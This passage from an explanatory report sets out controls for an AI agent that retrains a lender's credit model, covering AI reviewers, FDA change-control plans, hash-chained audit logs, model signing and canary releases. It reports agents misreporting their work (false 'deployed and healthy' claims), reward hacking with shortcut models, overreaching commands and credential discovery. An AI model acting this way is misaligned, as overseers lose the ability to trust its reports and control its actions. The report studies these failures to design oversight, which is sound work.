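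DORA's warning about delay still applies, because the lender goes on using a model that is losing accuracy while version 15 waits for a validator. Slow approval also encourages teams to bundle changes into larger releases, which DORA links to more failures. None of these sources measured whether independent validation prevents loan losses, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on supervisors' expectations. A sensible compromise is to let colleagues review changes that cannot affect a score and have validators review those that can, without a board meeting for either. DORA also recommends making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. A two-day validation is too slow for that, which is another reason to limit emergency changes to versions that a validator has already examined.

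### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could take over some of the validators' work. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 that the AI missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The two tended to miss the same commands, since the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the AI's.

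An obviously dangerous command is easier to judge than a subtly flawed credit model, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The AI reviewer may also look independent of the agent but share its errors, especially if both run on the same underlying model. Telukunta and colleagues cite a review of large deployments that lists this as a risk. The evidence on reviewers is thin. In BAITBENCH, asking agents to judge whether their own experiments were valid did not reduce reward hacking, which suggests that self-review is weak. But Anthropic's approver is also a Claude model and caught most of Claude's overreaching actions, though it had different instructions and could not see the agent's explanations. Neither test compared reviewers from the same model family with reviewers from another. The lender could make this comparison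 by planting faults in old candidate models and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many they both miss.

Merge statistics cannot show whether an AI reviewer catches more faults. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's Copilot had a 21.5% lower chance of merging at any given moment than the comparison group. This may be because Copilot caught more faults or because the bots wrote worse code.

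For now, the lender can let an AI reviewer send candidate models back to the agent but not approve them. The reviewer could check the data query and training script for known mistakes, and check that the agent's documentation matches the commands it ran. Mistaken objections would take up some of the agent's time, but a validator would still have a chance to catch any fault the reviewer missed. The validator should record a judgement before opening the AI's report, because a report that lists no problems could lead them to stop looking.

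## Approving a range of changes in advance

The lender's validators can save time by approving a type of change once instead of examining each change. People first agree on the limits, the method and the tests. Any later change that stays within the limits and passes the tests can then go live without separate approval.

IT departments already approve some routine changes in advance. ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services, calls these standard changes. BMC, which sells IT management software, describes them as low-risk, pre-authorised, well understood and fully documented. *Change Management*, the guide Metro State university wrote for its own IT services, adds that a defined event must trigger the change and that the steps must be proven. All other changes except emergencies go through the full approval process.

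Adding a machine to the lender's scoring service when traffic passes a set level would be a good standard change, because the result is the same every time. Retraining may follow identical steps each month, but every run produces a new model, so proven steps do not guarantee a good result. To approve retraining in advance, the lender also has to set limits on the resulting model.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

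Makers of medical devices face a similar problem. In the United States, they generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device, and again for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrained its model every few months would have to keep applying. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes it intends to make, with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

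FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. The December 2024 version has the same three parts and explains at length what each should contain.

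The first part in the 2024 text is the description of modifications, where the maker lists each change and the reason for it, and states how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same ones. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. These might include retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting another make of scanner, or improving results for patients about whom the maker previously had too little data.

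The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects for each change:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, which the maker must fix beforehand.
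- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how it will monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version.

The third part, the impact assessment, compares the unmodified device with a version containing each change on its own, and sets out the benefits and risks. It must also cover how one change affects another and what happens if the maker introduces all of them.

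### Automatic updates, exclusions and failed tests

In its 2024 text, the FDA says it will consider plans for software that updates itself, though it regards automatic changes as more complex. It suggests that makers define boundaries for these changes and discuss them with the agency first.

A plan cannot change what the device is for. The 2024 text gives a hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A retrained version that meets this condition needs no new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The maker must apply again before claiming this ability, because the plan contained no tests for predictions.

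The method matters as much as the type of change. In another example, a maker's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the maker has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct. The maker therefore needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

If a candidate fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. At the lender, a person should decide whether to allow a retest, because an agent could blame each failure on an unrelated cause and keep testing until a candidate passed by luck.

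A maker that departs from its plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can try to seize the device or obtain a court order. Changing the plan generally requires a new authorisation. The lender needs the same rule because an agent that could edit the plan could give itself permission to make any change.

### Fibresolve and the number of plans in use

The Fibresolve software analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version developed under a PCCP. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

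The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan, they had to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. Version 2 detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. The change in the detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed even though the developers hadn't shown that it was better. The margin is generous, because a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 detects.

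The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Its two new mistakes are 0.9% of the cases that version 1 got right, which would have been too many to pass Akhtyamov's admission rule.

The paper, co-written by employees of the maker, Imvaria, describes the plan as part of the original authorisation. However, the FDA's database lists a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 7 November 2025, and the clearance letter says that this decision included a review of the plan. Both accounts could be right if the company submitted a revised plan.

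Few devices have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 devices cleared or approved in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since. However, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that a newer study also found most makers were not using them. *AEGIS* puts the number of authorised devices at over 1,500 by June 2026 and says that makers generally keep their models fixed after authorisation.

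One reason may be that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. This is less of a problem for the lender, which already knows it will want to retrain its credit model on newer loans.

The counts do not show how specific the plans are. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and tests, but makers may leave out trade secrets. Fibresolve's developers keep the full design and training procedure of version 2 private. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance but, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

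### A plan for the lender

The lender's plan can be much narrower than Fibresolve's. The figures below are invented, and a real lender would test its own figures on past data before setting them.

| Subject | What the plan allows |
|---|---|
| Training data | Loans from a 36-month window ending 12 months before training, selected by an approved query |
| Model | The same scoring formula and the same twenty inputs; only the coefficients may change |
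| Everything else in the release bundle | No changes, including to the 8% cut-off |
| Prediction error on hidden loans | Lower than the live version's by more than chance would explain, lower than version 14's, and no more than 2% above version 14's in any customer group |
| Approval rate | Within 2 percentage points of version 14's overall, and within 3 points in any customer group |
| Changed decisions | No more than 5% differ from version 14's |
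| Frequency | One promotion a month, with at most three attempts at the gate |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |
| Stop conditions | Two months without a passing candidate, any rollback, a rise of a quarter in missed first payments, or a change in the law or lending policy |

The data window ends a year before training so that every loan has had time to default, but this means the model learns nothing from the most recent borrowers. Missed first payments are a stop condition because they appear within weeks.

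The validator, the model owner, operations and compliance approve the plan together and sign its digest. Anna should not be one of the approvers if she delegated the training. Each month, the gate's account checks the candidate against the plan and issues an approval for that exact release bundle. The deployment service accepts the approval only if the plan is still in force. Six separate validations at two days each would take 12 working days, so the plan saves time even if the validators spend a week on it.

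Suppose the agent trains version 15 within these rules, and the new version passes the accuracy tests. As in the earlier example, it produces 50 new refusals and 30 new approvals a day. This changes 4% of decisions and lowers the approval rate from 60% to 59%, which the plan allows. About 200 of the day's applicants are self-employed. If 5 of the new refusals and 3 of the new approvals are in this group, its approval rate falls by one percentage point. The plan allows this too, so version 15 can go live without further sign-off.

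Suppose instead that 20 of the 50 new refusals are self-employed applicants and everything else is the same. The group's approval rate falls by 8.5 points, far more than the plan allows, even though the overall figures have not changed. Version 15 then needs the ordinary approvals, including one from compliance. It may still be the better model, because self-employed borrowers may have become riskier, but people should decide whether the lender acts on that.

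If an agent adds a twenty-first input, the candidate model falls outside the plan and goes to the validators, however accurate it is.

### Small changes that add up

If the plan compared each candidate only with the live version, every monthly change could lower the approval rate by another 2 points. After six months, the rate could have fallen from 60% to 48%. The agent would cause the same drop by lowering the cut-off to 6%, which needs three separate approvals. Comparing every candidate with version 14 limits the total drop to 2 points.

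The approval rate could also stay at 60% while each new version refused different people. The limit on changed decisions guards against this, again because each new version is compared with version 14.

The lender needs to compare each candidate's accuracy with that of both version 14 and the live model. Version 14 gets less accurate as drift continues, so by the fifth month a candidate could beat it and still be less accurate than the live model. The FDA's 2024 text likewise recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version.

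Even with both comparisons, some worse models will pass by chance. Suppose six candidates are each slightly worse than the live version, and the gate wrongly passes 5% of such candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Statisticians call a gradual decline through repeated approvals "bio-creep". In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control the error rate over the whole series. Rules that controlled this error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes that would have been approved without that control.

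Those guarantees may not hold for the lender. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. The lender is retraining because its applicants are changing. A short plan with few promotions and a fresh set of hidden loans each month reduces the risk, but the lender cannot calculate exactly how much remains.

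If the lender uses the live version as the starting point at each renewal of the plan, the approval rate can move another 2 points every six months. Before the approvers make the live version the new reference, they should see how it compares with version 14 and validate it fully.

A fixed reference can also block an accurate model. If unemployment jumps, such a model ought to refuse many more applicants, which will take it past the 2-point limit. The lender would then keep using an outdated model until people had reviewed the new one. A candidate that fails only the approval-rate limits should therefore go to the front of the validators' queue.

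### When the agent chooses the change

The FDA's approach relies on knowing the method in advance. Approvers can test a fixed procedure on data from earlier years, but they learn much less from testing an agent this way if it can change its method from month to month.

The limits on the result would still apply, but they protect only against problems that the lender thought to measure. An agent searching hundreds of options could find a model that is more accurate overall but worse for a group the plan does not mention, such as people who have recently moved house. Ordinary retraining could do this too, but a wide search makes it more likely. The agents in BAITBENCH often submitted models that relied on a shortcut even when they had noticed it, so the lender cannot assume that its agent would report such a problem.

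Evidence that advance approval works under these conditions is lacking. Fibresolve's developers made only one change, and they chose it themselves. The research on bio-creep concerns rules for accepting changes. A good rule would help with an agent's candidates too, but it cannot make up for a missing test.

The lender's plan largely avoids the problem by leaving the agent little to decide. The agent can choose when to retrain and whether to submit the result, but the query, formula and inputs are fixed. An ordinary pipeline could do almost the same job. The agent would be more useful if it could also choose the data window or drop an unreliable input, but then the approvers would know less about what they were approving.

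Before allowing that, the lender could test the agent on past data. It would give the agent only the loan data available at the start of 2022, let it work under the proposed plan month by month, and compare its models' predictions with what borrowers did. The results might be too favourable, since the language model behind the agent may have learned from its training data how the economy developed after 2022. They would also apply only to the agent tested, so the plan should name the agent's language model and the version of its harness, and lapse if either changes.

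## What the change log must record

The lender may have to explain its decisions months later, whether people approved version 15 individually or under a plan. Suppose the lender refuses a self-employed applicant on 12 November 2026 and she complains the following March. An investigator needs to know which version scored her application, who or what put that version into service, on whose instruction, on what evidence, and with whose approval.

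*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar inquiry at an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs the version and settings in use at the time, the approvals behind them and any emergency fixes, but this information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes recording approvals and waivers in the same chronological log as the technical events.

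### A complete record for version 15

The invented record below, with digests shortened, contains the answers to the investigator's questions. Each entry names the service that writes it, because a record's value depends on who could have written or changed it.

| Question | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Which version made the decision? | Release bundle 9b27…c4, with model file 51de…08 and an 8% cut-off | Scoring service, with every decision |
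| What put it there? | Moved "champion" from version 14 to version 15 on 12 November 2026 at 10:00 | Deployment service |
| Which agent trained it? | credit-retraining-agent, using its supplier's language model dated 14 September 2026 and harness a0c3…5e | Gateway between the agent and its language model |
| On whose instruction? | Anna's standing delegation, valid to 31 December: "Retrain the credit model after a drift alert and submit the best candidate." Alert on 9 November at 01:40 | Identity service and drift monitor |
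| From what data? | Query 77f1…b9, returning 1,180,000 loans made from November 2022 to October 2025; data digest e4d0…21 | Training service |
| With what code? | Script 2c8a…6f, software image 90be…13, random seed 4071; output file 51de…08 | Training service |
| Under what number? | Candidate 63 in the development registry, registered on 9 November at 02:34 | Registry |
| What did the tests find? | On 20,000 hidden loans, prediction error 2.8% below version 14's (95% interval 1.1% to 4.5%); 4% of decisions changed | Automated gate |
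| What else did the agent submit? | Candidate 61: rejected, self-employed approval rate down 8.5 points. Candidate 62: rejected, no better than version 14 | Automated gate |
| Who approved it? | The named validator, model owner and operations manager signed bundle 9b27…c4 on 11 November; valid for one release until 18 November | Approval system |
| What can replace it? | Version 14, bundle 3fa0…77, with its own cut-off and software | Deployment service |

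If the lender promoted version 15 under an advance plan, the approval entry would record the plan's digest, who signed the plan, and the gate's result showing that the candidate was within the limits.

An entry must include the details that determined an action's effect. "Alias changed" would be of little use without the old and new versions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this gap in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

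The log should include rejected candidates because version 15 would otherwise look like the agent's only attempt, when it might be the best of fifty. These entries would also show whether the agent had kept submitting near-copies of candidate 61 until one passed the limit for self-employed applicants. If the digest of a rejected file appears among the scoring service's decisions, something has bypassed the gate. Rejections can also show that a gate is too strict. Akhtyamov's simulations produced 43,814 log records for both rejected and admitted candidates, so he could count how often the gate had blocked a correct repair.

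### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

When the agent finishes, it will probably report that the tests passed and version 15 is ready. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports against the conversations and commands that preceded them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In a case they studied separately, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. The lender's agent could make the same mistake if it moved the alias while the scoring service still had version 14 in memory.

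The reports concern software in general, so 37% is not an estimate for credit models. They do suggest that claims of success need more checking than reports of failure. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports*, 69% of a separate set of 339 disputed claims overstated what the agent had achieved. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that described failure or partial completion.

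The session log is better evidence than a summary, as the SageMaker trial showed, where the log was accurate and the README was misleading. But the harness writes that log and can leave things out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. One of them, SWE-agent, accepts only one command per reply. When a language model sent several, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the record had gaps caused by this kind of refusal or one other kind.

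Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked language models to spot the altered copies. The model that best distinguished them from the originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The researchers also kept a separate log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the language model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing this log with the harness's own exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

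The lender can make a similar comparison because its training service, registry, deployment service and scoring service each keep their own log. The agent must not be able to write to these logs directly. Each day, a program can compare the promotions in the deployment log with the bundle digests in the scoring service's decisions. If the digest doesn't change after a promotion, the new version never went live. If it changes when no promotion was logged, someone or something bypassed the deployment service.

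Zhao applies the same reasoning to broad claims such as "a person approves every change to the credit model". Before anyone can check this claim, the lender must specify the approval policy and its version, the changes and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. One promotion without a matching approval disproves the claim, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the lender needs evidence that its logs captured every change, and a matching approval for each. A click on "yes" in the agent's chat window would not count as an approval, because the agent's own software recorded it. If a storage failure destroyed the approval log for the hour in question, the investigator should report that the answer is unknown.

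### The Soei study

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often agents hand back code without checking it. They used every transcript from the agent mode of VS Code Copilot, a coding tool, on Khan's workstation at Intel. This gave them 45 sessions from 23 April to 5 October 2026, with 20,577 tool executions. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 of these changed code.

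An episode counted as unverified if no check followed the last code edit. Compiling the code, running tests, running the edited script and opening the changed page in a browser all counted as checks. A program with fixed rules labelled 224 of the 893 episodes, or 25.1%, as unverified. Khan then audited 30 episodes with each label and found that 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" labels were correct. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

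0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234,

so about 23.4% of the episodes ended without a check, with a 95% interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), no check came between the edit and the completion mark.

The study covers one developer and one product, and Khan audited labels for his own sessions. The result also depends on what counts as a check, since the first version of the program recognised fewer kinds and gave 42.1%. The program could not detect anything Khan tested by hand, so he may have checked more of the work than it recorded. But it also counted checks that failed. A substantial share of edits does seem to have gone unchecked in these sessions, but the lender's rate could be quite different.

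The lender can avoid the same gap if each test result, like each approval, includes the digest of what it covers. A test run before the last edit then does not count.

Khan and K S also found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits failed or never finished, so a log that records only requests would include changes that never happened. Work often continued in a later session, with a median gap of 8.8 days between one session changing a file and another reading it. Searching for sessions that started within ten minutes of another ending found only 6 of 24 linked pairs. The lender's agent might edit the loan query one week and train version 15 with it the next. The query's digest would connect these two sessions, which are too far apart to match by timestamp.

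### How a hash chain exposes tampering

The lender also needs to know whether anyone has altered its logs since the services wrote them. In a hash chain, each record depends on the one before it. Let rᵢ be the contents of record i, including its sequence number, and let H be the function that computes a digest. The record's hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value, h₀. Each record stores both its own hash and the previous one.

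Suppose record 1 is the rejection of candidate 61, record 2 the rejection of candidate 62, record 3 the gate's pass for candidate 63, and record 4 the promotion of version 15. Someone deletes record 2 to hide a failed attempt:

1. The checking program starts from h₀, recomputes h₁ and finds that it matches the hash stored in record 1.
2. It moves to the next surviving record, which has sequence number 3, so a number is missing.
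3. Record 3 stores h₂ as the previous hash, but the record now before it has the hash h₁. The check fails.
4. If the person renumbers record 3 and replaces h₂ with h₁, the hash of record 3 changes. The hash it stores is then wrong, and correcting that breaks the link to record 4.

Swapping records 2 and 3 also breaks the chain, because record 3 would follow record 1 while still storing h₂. To hide either change, the person must recompute every hash from that point to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, includes a check that finds the first break and reports whether a number is missing, a link is wrong or a record's contents have changed. The prototype that Khan and K S built verified 42,398 events in about a third of a second on a laptop.

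Deleting record 4 is harder to detect, because no later record refers to it and the shorter chain still passes verification. The chain also doesn't reveal events that were never logged. If the agent redirects the live endpoint and no service records it, the sequence numbers will have no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

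A hash chain can also verify when a record in it is false. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the harness's hash chain verified in all 28. Anyone who controls the whole log can also change a record and recompute the hashes from that point on, which leaves the new chain internally consistent.

### Custody, timestamps and the order of writing

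The lender can make the log harder to rewrite by storing it in a cloud account that its security team runs. The services may add records there but not change or delete them, and neither Anna nor the agent has administrative access. This protects the lender against one engineer or agent acting alone, but not against collusion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

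An external timestamp reduces that dependence. Every hour, the lender can send the latest hash to an outside service that uses RFC 3161. The service receives no applicant data and returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. If someone later rewrites record 2, the new chain will not produce the hash in the token. A token obtained after record 4 was written would also expose that record's deletion. Changes to records written since the last token can still go unnoticed if they are made before the next one, so a promotion should trigger a token immediately. The lender should keep copies of the tokens outside its own control, or someone could delete them along with the records. A timestamp shows that a hash existed by a certain time, but not that the underlying record was true.

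If the deployment service moved the alias before writing to the log and then crashed, version 15 could be live with no record of its promotion. Akhtyamov therefore requires a successful log entry before deployment. But a crash after the entry and before the alias moved would leave a record of a promotion that never happened. The lender's service can write "starting", move the alias, confirm which bundle the scoring service has loaded, and then write "completed" or "failed". Someone should investigate any "starting" entry that has no matching outcome.

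### Signed models and build provenance

A digest detects a changed model only if the checker has a trustworthy copy of the original digest. If the training service signs the digest with a private key, the digest can be distributed with the model, and anyone with the matching public key can check both the file and the signer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common format for these signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has software that can sign models of any type or size. Companies can sign with their own keys or certificates, or with Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software.

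Maruseac recommends checking a model's signature when it reaches a model hub, when a company selects it for deployment and when another model uses it as an input. At the lender, the deployment service could check version 15's signature before promotion, and the scoring service could check it again when it loads the model. The agent must not be able to use the signing key, or it could sign a substitute model. A model with a valid signature can still be inaccurate.

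Some companies already use the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, the package page for the signing software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still gave the October 2025 release an "alpha" label. Dataset signatures were still only planned when OpenSSF announced the first stable release, so the lender would have to record the digest of its loan data separately.

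A signature shows which service signed a file but not how that service produced it. Build provenance records the code, inputs and steps behind the file. SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades how securely software is produced. Version 1.2, released in November 2025 and still current, added a track for source code. According to SLSA's *What's new*, Level 2 of this track focuses on history and provenance, and Level 3 on continuously enforcing technical controls. A later working draft adds tracks for the build environment and outside dependencies.

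SLSA recommends a provenance format but does not require one. It focuses on software, so the lender would have to treat each training job as a build and list the query, loan data and random seed among the inputs. The training service should write and sign this provenance, because a record written by the agent's script would be only another report by the agent.

### Tracing a change and repeating it

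With these records, the investigator can trace the applicant's rejection to version 15 and to the people who approved that version. Akhtyamov distinguishes tracing a decision in this way from reproducing a system's behaviour, which takes more than a change log.

The lender can easily reproduce the refusal if it has kept the release bundle and the exact inputs for that application, because the same scoring formula will give the same result. To rebuild version 15 from scratch, the lender needs the original loan data as well as its digest, and the same code, software and random seed. Even then, different processors may round numbers differently, so the new file could have a different digest even though the model's decisions are the same.

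Repeating the agent's work is much less reliable. Given the same instruction, the agent might choose a different data window, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the supplier may have changed the model. For hosted language models, Akhtyamov recommends fixing the model version and text-generation settings, recording the responses from tools, and regularly running a fixed set of prompts to detect changes. Khan and K S report that replaying their log twice gave identical results, but they repeated only the analysis of the log and did not run the agent again.

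The investigator does not need the agent to repeat its choices, because the log identifies the query and script it used. But the payslip reader's output affects each score, and the supplier may withdraw that model before the complaint arrives. The lender should therefore store the income figure the model extracted for every application.

### Retention, personal data and secrets

The lender needs to keep the change log for as long as someone may question a decision, which could be years after version 15 is no longer in use, and the law may set a minimum period. It should not keep complete agent transcripts for that long by default. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were human prompts, and the rest were the agents' messages and tool inputs. An agent that can read old transcripts could find a working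 token there, much as the agent at PocketOS found one in an unrelated file. The lender's transcripts might also contain applicants' names and incomes.

Khan and K S's prototype removes prompts, messages, commands and file contents before it writes to its log. They found no credentials in the log, as expected after removing most of the text that could contain them. However, an investigator cannot read what the user asked the agent to do. The lender could instead scan the user's short instruction for secrets, then keep it in the permanent log with identities, digests, test results and approvals. It could put full transcripts in a separate encrypted store with fewer readers and a shorter retention period.

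Deleting a transcript does not have to break the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content and adds a record of the erasure, and the earlier hashes remain valid. The same method would let the lender delete an applicant's details while keeping proof that it made a decision.

A plain digest is poor protection for a short item such as an income or a customer number, because someone can compute the digest of every possible value and look for a match. The lender should combine each such item with a random secret before computing the digest, and destroy the secret when it deletes the data.

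## Staged release and rollback

If the lender moves the "champion" alias to version 15 in one step, the new model decides every application, and any fault that the gate and the approvers missed affects 2,000 applicants a day. In a staged release, version 15 first scores live applications without deciding any, then decides a small share, and finally decides all of them. The lender writes down beforehand which results would make it stop the release, and can reuse the limits from its plan for routine retraining.

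| Stage | Decided by version 15 | What the lender measures | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nothing | Decisions that differ from version 14's, overall and by customer group | More than 5% of decisions differ, or the approval rate moves by more than 2 points overall or 3 in any group |
| Canary release | 5% of applications, or 100 a day | Errors, response time, complaints and the approval rate | Any decision that does not follow from the score and the cut-off, or a statistically significant fall in the approval rate |
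| Full release | All applications | The same, plus missed first payments and later defaults | A rise of a quarter in missed first payments, or any result outside the limits for the shadow run |

The shadow run affects nobody, so it can take place before the approvers sign, giving them figures on that week's applicants. Their approval should cover both later stages. The seven-day limit on that approval should apply only to the start of the canary release, or the approval would expire halfway through.

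### Scoring applications without using the scores

During the shadow run, both versions score every live application, but the lender acts only on version 14's score. A week-long run includes a weekend and gives 14,000 comparisons. If version 15 refused 50 applications a day that version 14 approved, and approved 30 that version 14 refused, the two would differ on 560 decisions over the week, or 4%, and version 15 would pass.

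The gate has already compared the two versions on past loans, using stored inputs. The shadow run uses inputs as they arrive, so it can also reveal a field that is missing in live service or reaches the model too late. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to testing changes on live services, describes copying traffic in this way and warns that the copied traffic can disturb the live service if the shadow and live systems share components. Version 15 should not order its own report from a credit agency, because the agency might charge the lender for it and record a second search against the applicant. It can reuse the report fetched for version 14, but then the shadow run won't test whether version 15 can fetch one.

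Shadow runs are common at companies with many models. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that they cover over 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning. Automated shadow runs, which are on by default for supported uses, mainly check for shifts in predictions. Uber doesn't report how many faults these runs have caught.

### Deciding 100 applications a day

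In the canary release, version 15 makes real decisions. This lets the lender check things that a shadow run does not test, such as whether the decision system applies the right cut-off to the new scores and whether refusal letters give the right reasons. The lender should assign applicants to a version by customer number so that each always gets the same one. Otherwise, an applicant refused by version 15 could reapply an hour later and be approved by version 14.

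The lender has to record results separately for each version. In an example from Google, a new release fails 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is just 1%. The lender's problem would be even harder to see in the overall rate. If version 15 handled 5% of applications and approved 57% of them, while version 14 approved 60% of the rest, the overall approval rate would fall only from 60% to 59.85%.

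Large faults show up much sooner than small ones. If a wrong setting cut version 15's approval rate to 40%, about 50 canary cases, or half a day's worth, would usually be enough to detect it.

### How long a three-point fall takes to detect

Suppose version 15 lowers the approval rate from 60% to 57%, and the lender compares the canary applicants with everyone else. It wants a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two rates are really equal. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of canary cases it needs is approximately

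n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.57, and k is the number of applicants on version 14 for each one on version 15. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance (in a two-sided test) and power. With 5% of traffic on version 15, k is 19, so

n = 7.84 × (0.2451 + 0.0126)/0.0009 ≈ 2,250.

At 100 cases a day, this takes about 22 days. If the lender splits traffic evenly, k is 1 and

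n = 7.84 × (0.2451 + 0.2400)/0.0009 ≈ 4,230.

With an even split, each version gets 1,000 applicants a day, so the test takes a little over four days. This is faster than the 5% canary but exposes more people to the fault. If the fault wrongly denies loans to three in every hundred applicants, it harms about 67 people before the test is complete with the canary and about 127 with the even split.

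The scale is similar in an older post by Uber, where the company needed at least 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident that a new feature had not made a measure averaging about 0.8 more than 3% worse. Uber's models now make over 15 million predictions a second at peak, so the company can collect that many cases far faster than the lender can.

The calculation assumes a single test at the end. If the lender tests every day for 22 days and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 25%. The test can also stop a sound model. The shadow run predicted that version 15 would lower the approval rate by one point, and the approvers accepted that. A fall of that size would still produce a significant result about 15% of the time.

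The lender can avoid much of the wait by having version 14 score the canary applicants too, without using its scores. The lender can then compare two decisions about each applicant instead of comparing two groups of applicants. Suppose the three-point fall comes from 90 new refusals and 30 new approvals per 2,000 applicants, so that 6% of decisions change. The lender would need about 515 cases, or just over five days of the 5% canary. If the model itself caused the fall, the first day of the shadow run would probably have revealed it, so the comparison during the canary mainly checks for faults that arise when the lender starts using the new model's scores.

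Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can confuse the results. A week's shadow run and a 22-day canary would take nearly the whole month between retrainings. With version 14 scoring the same applicants, the two stages take less than two weeks, which leaves time to investigate a bad result.

### Why defaults take more than a year

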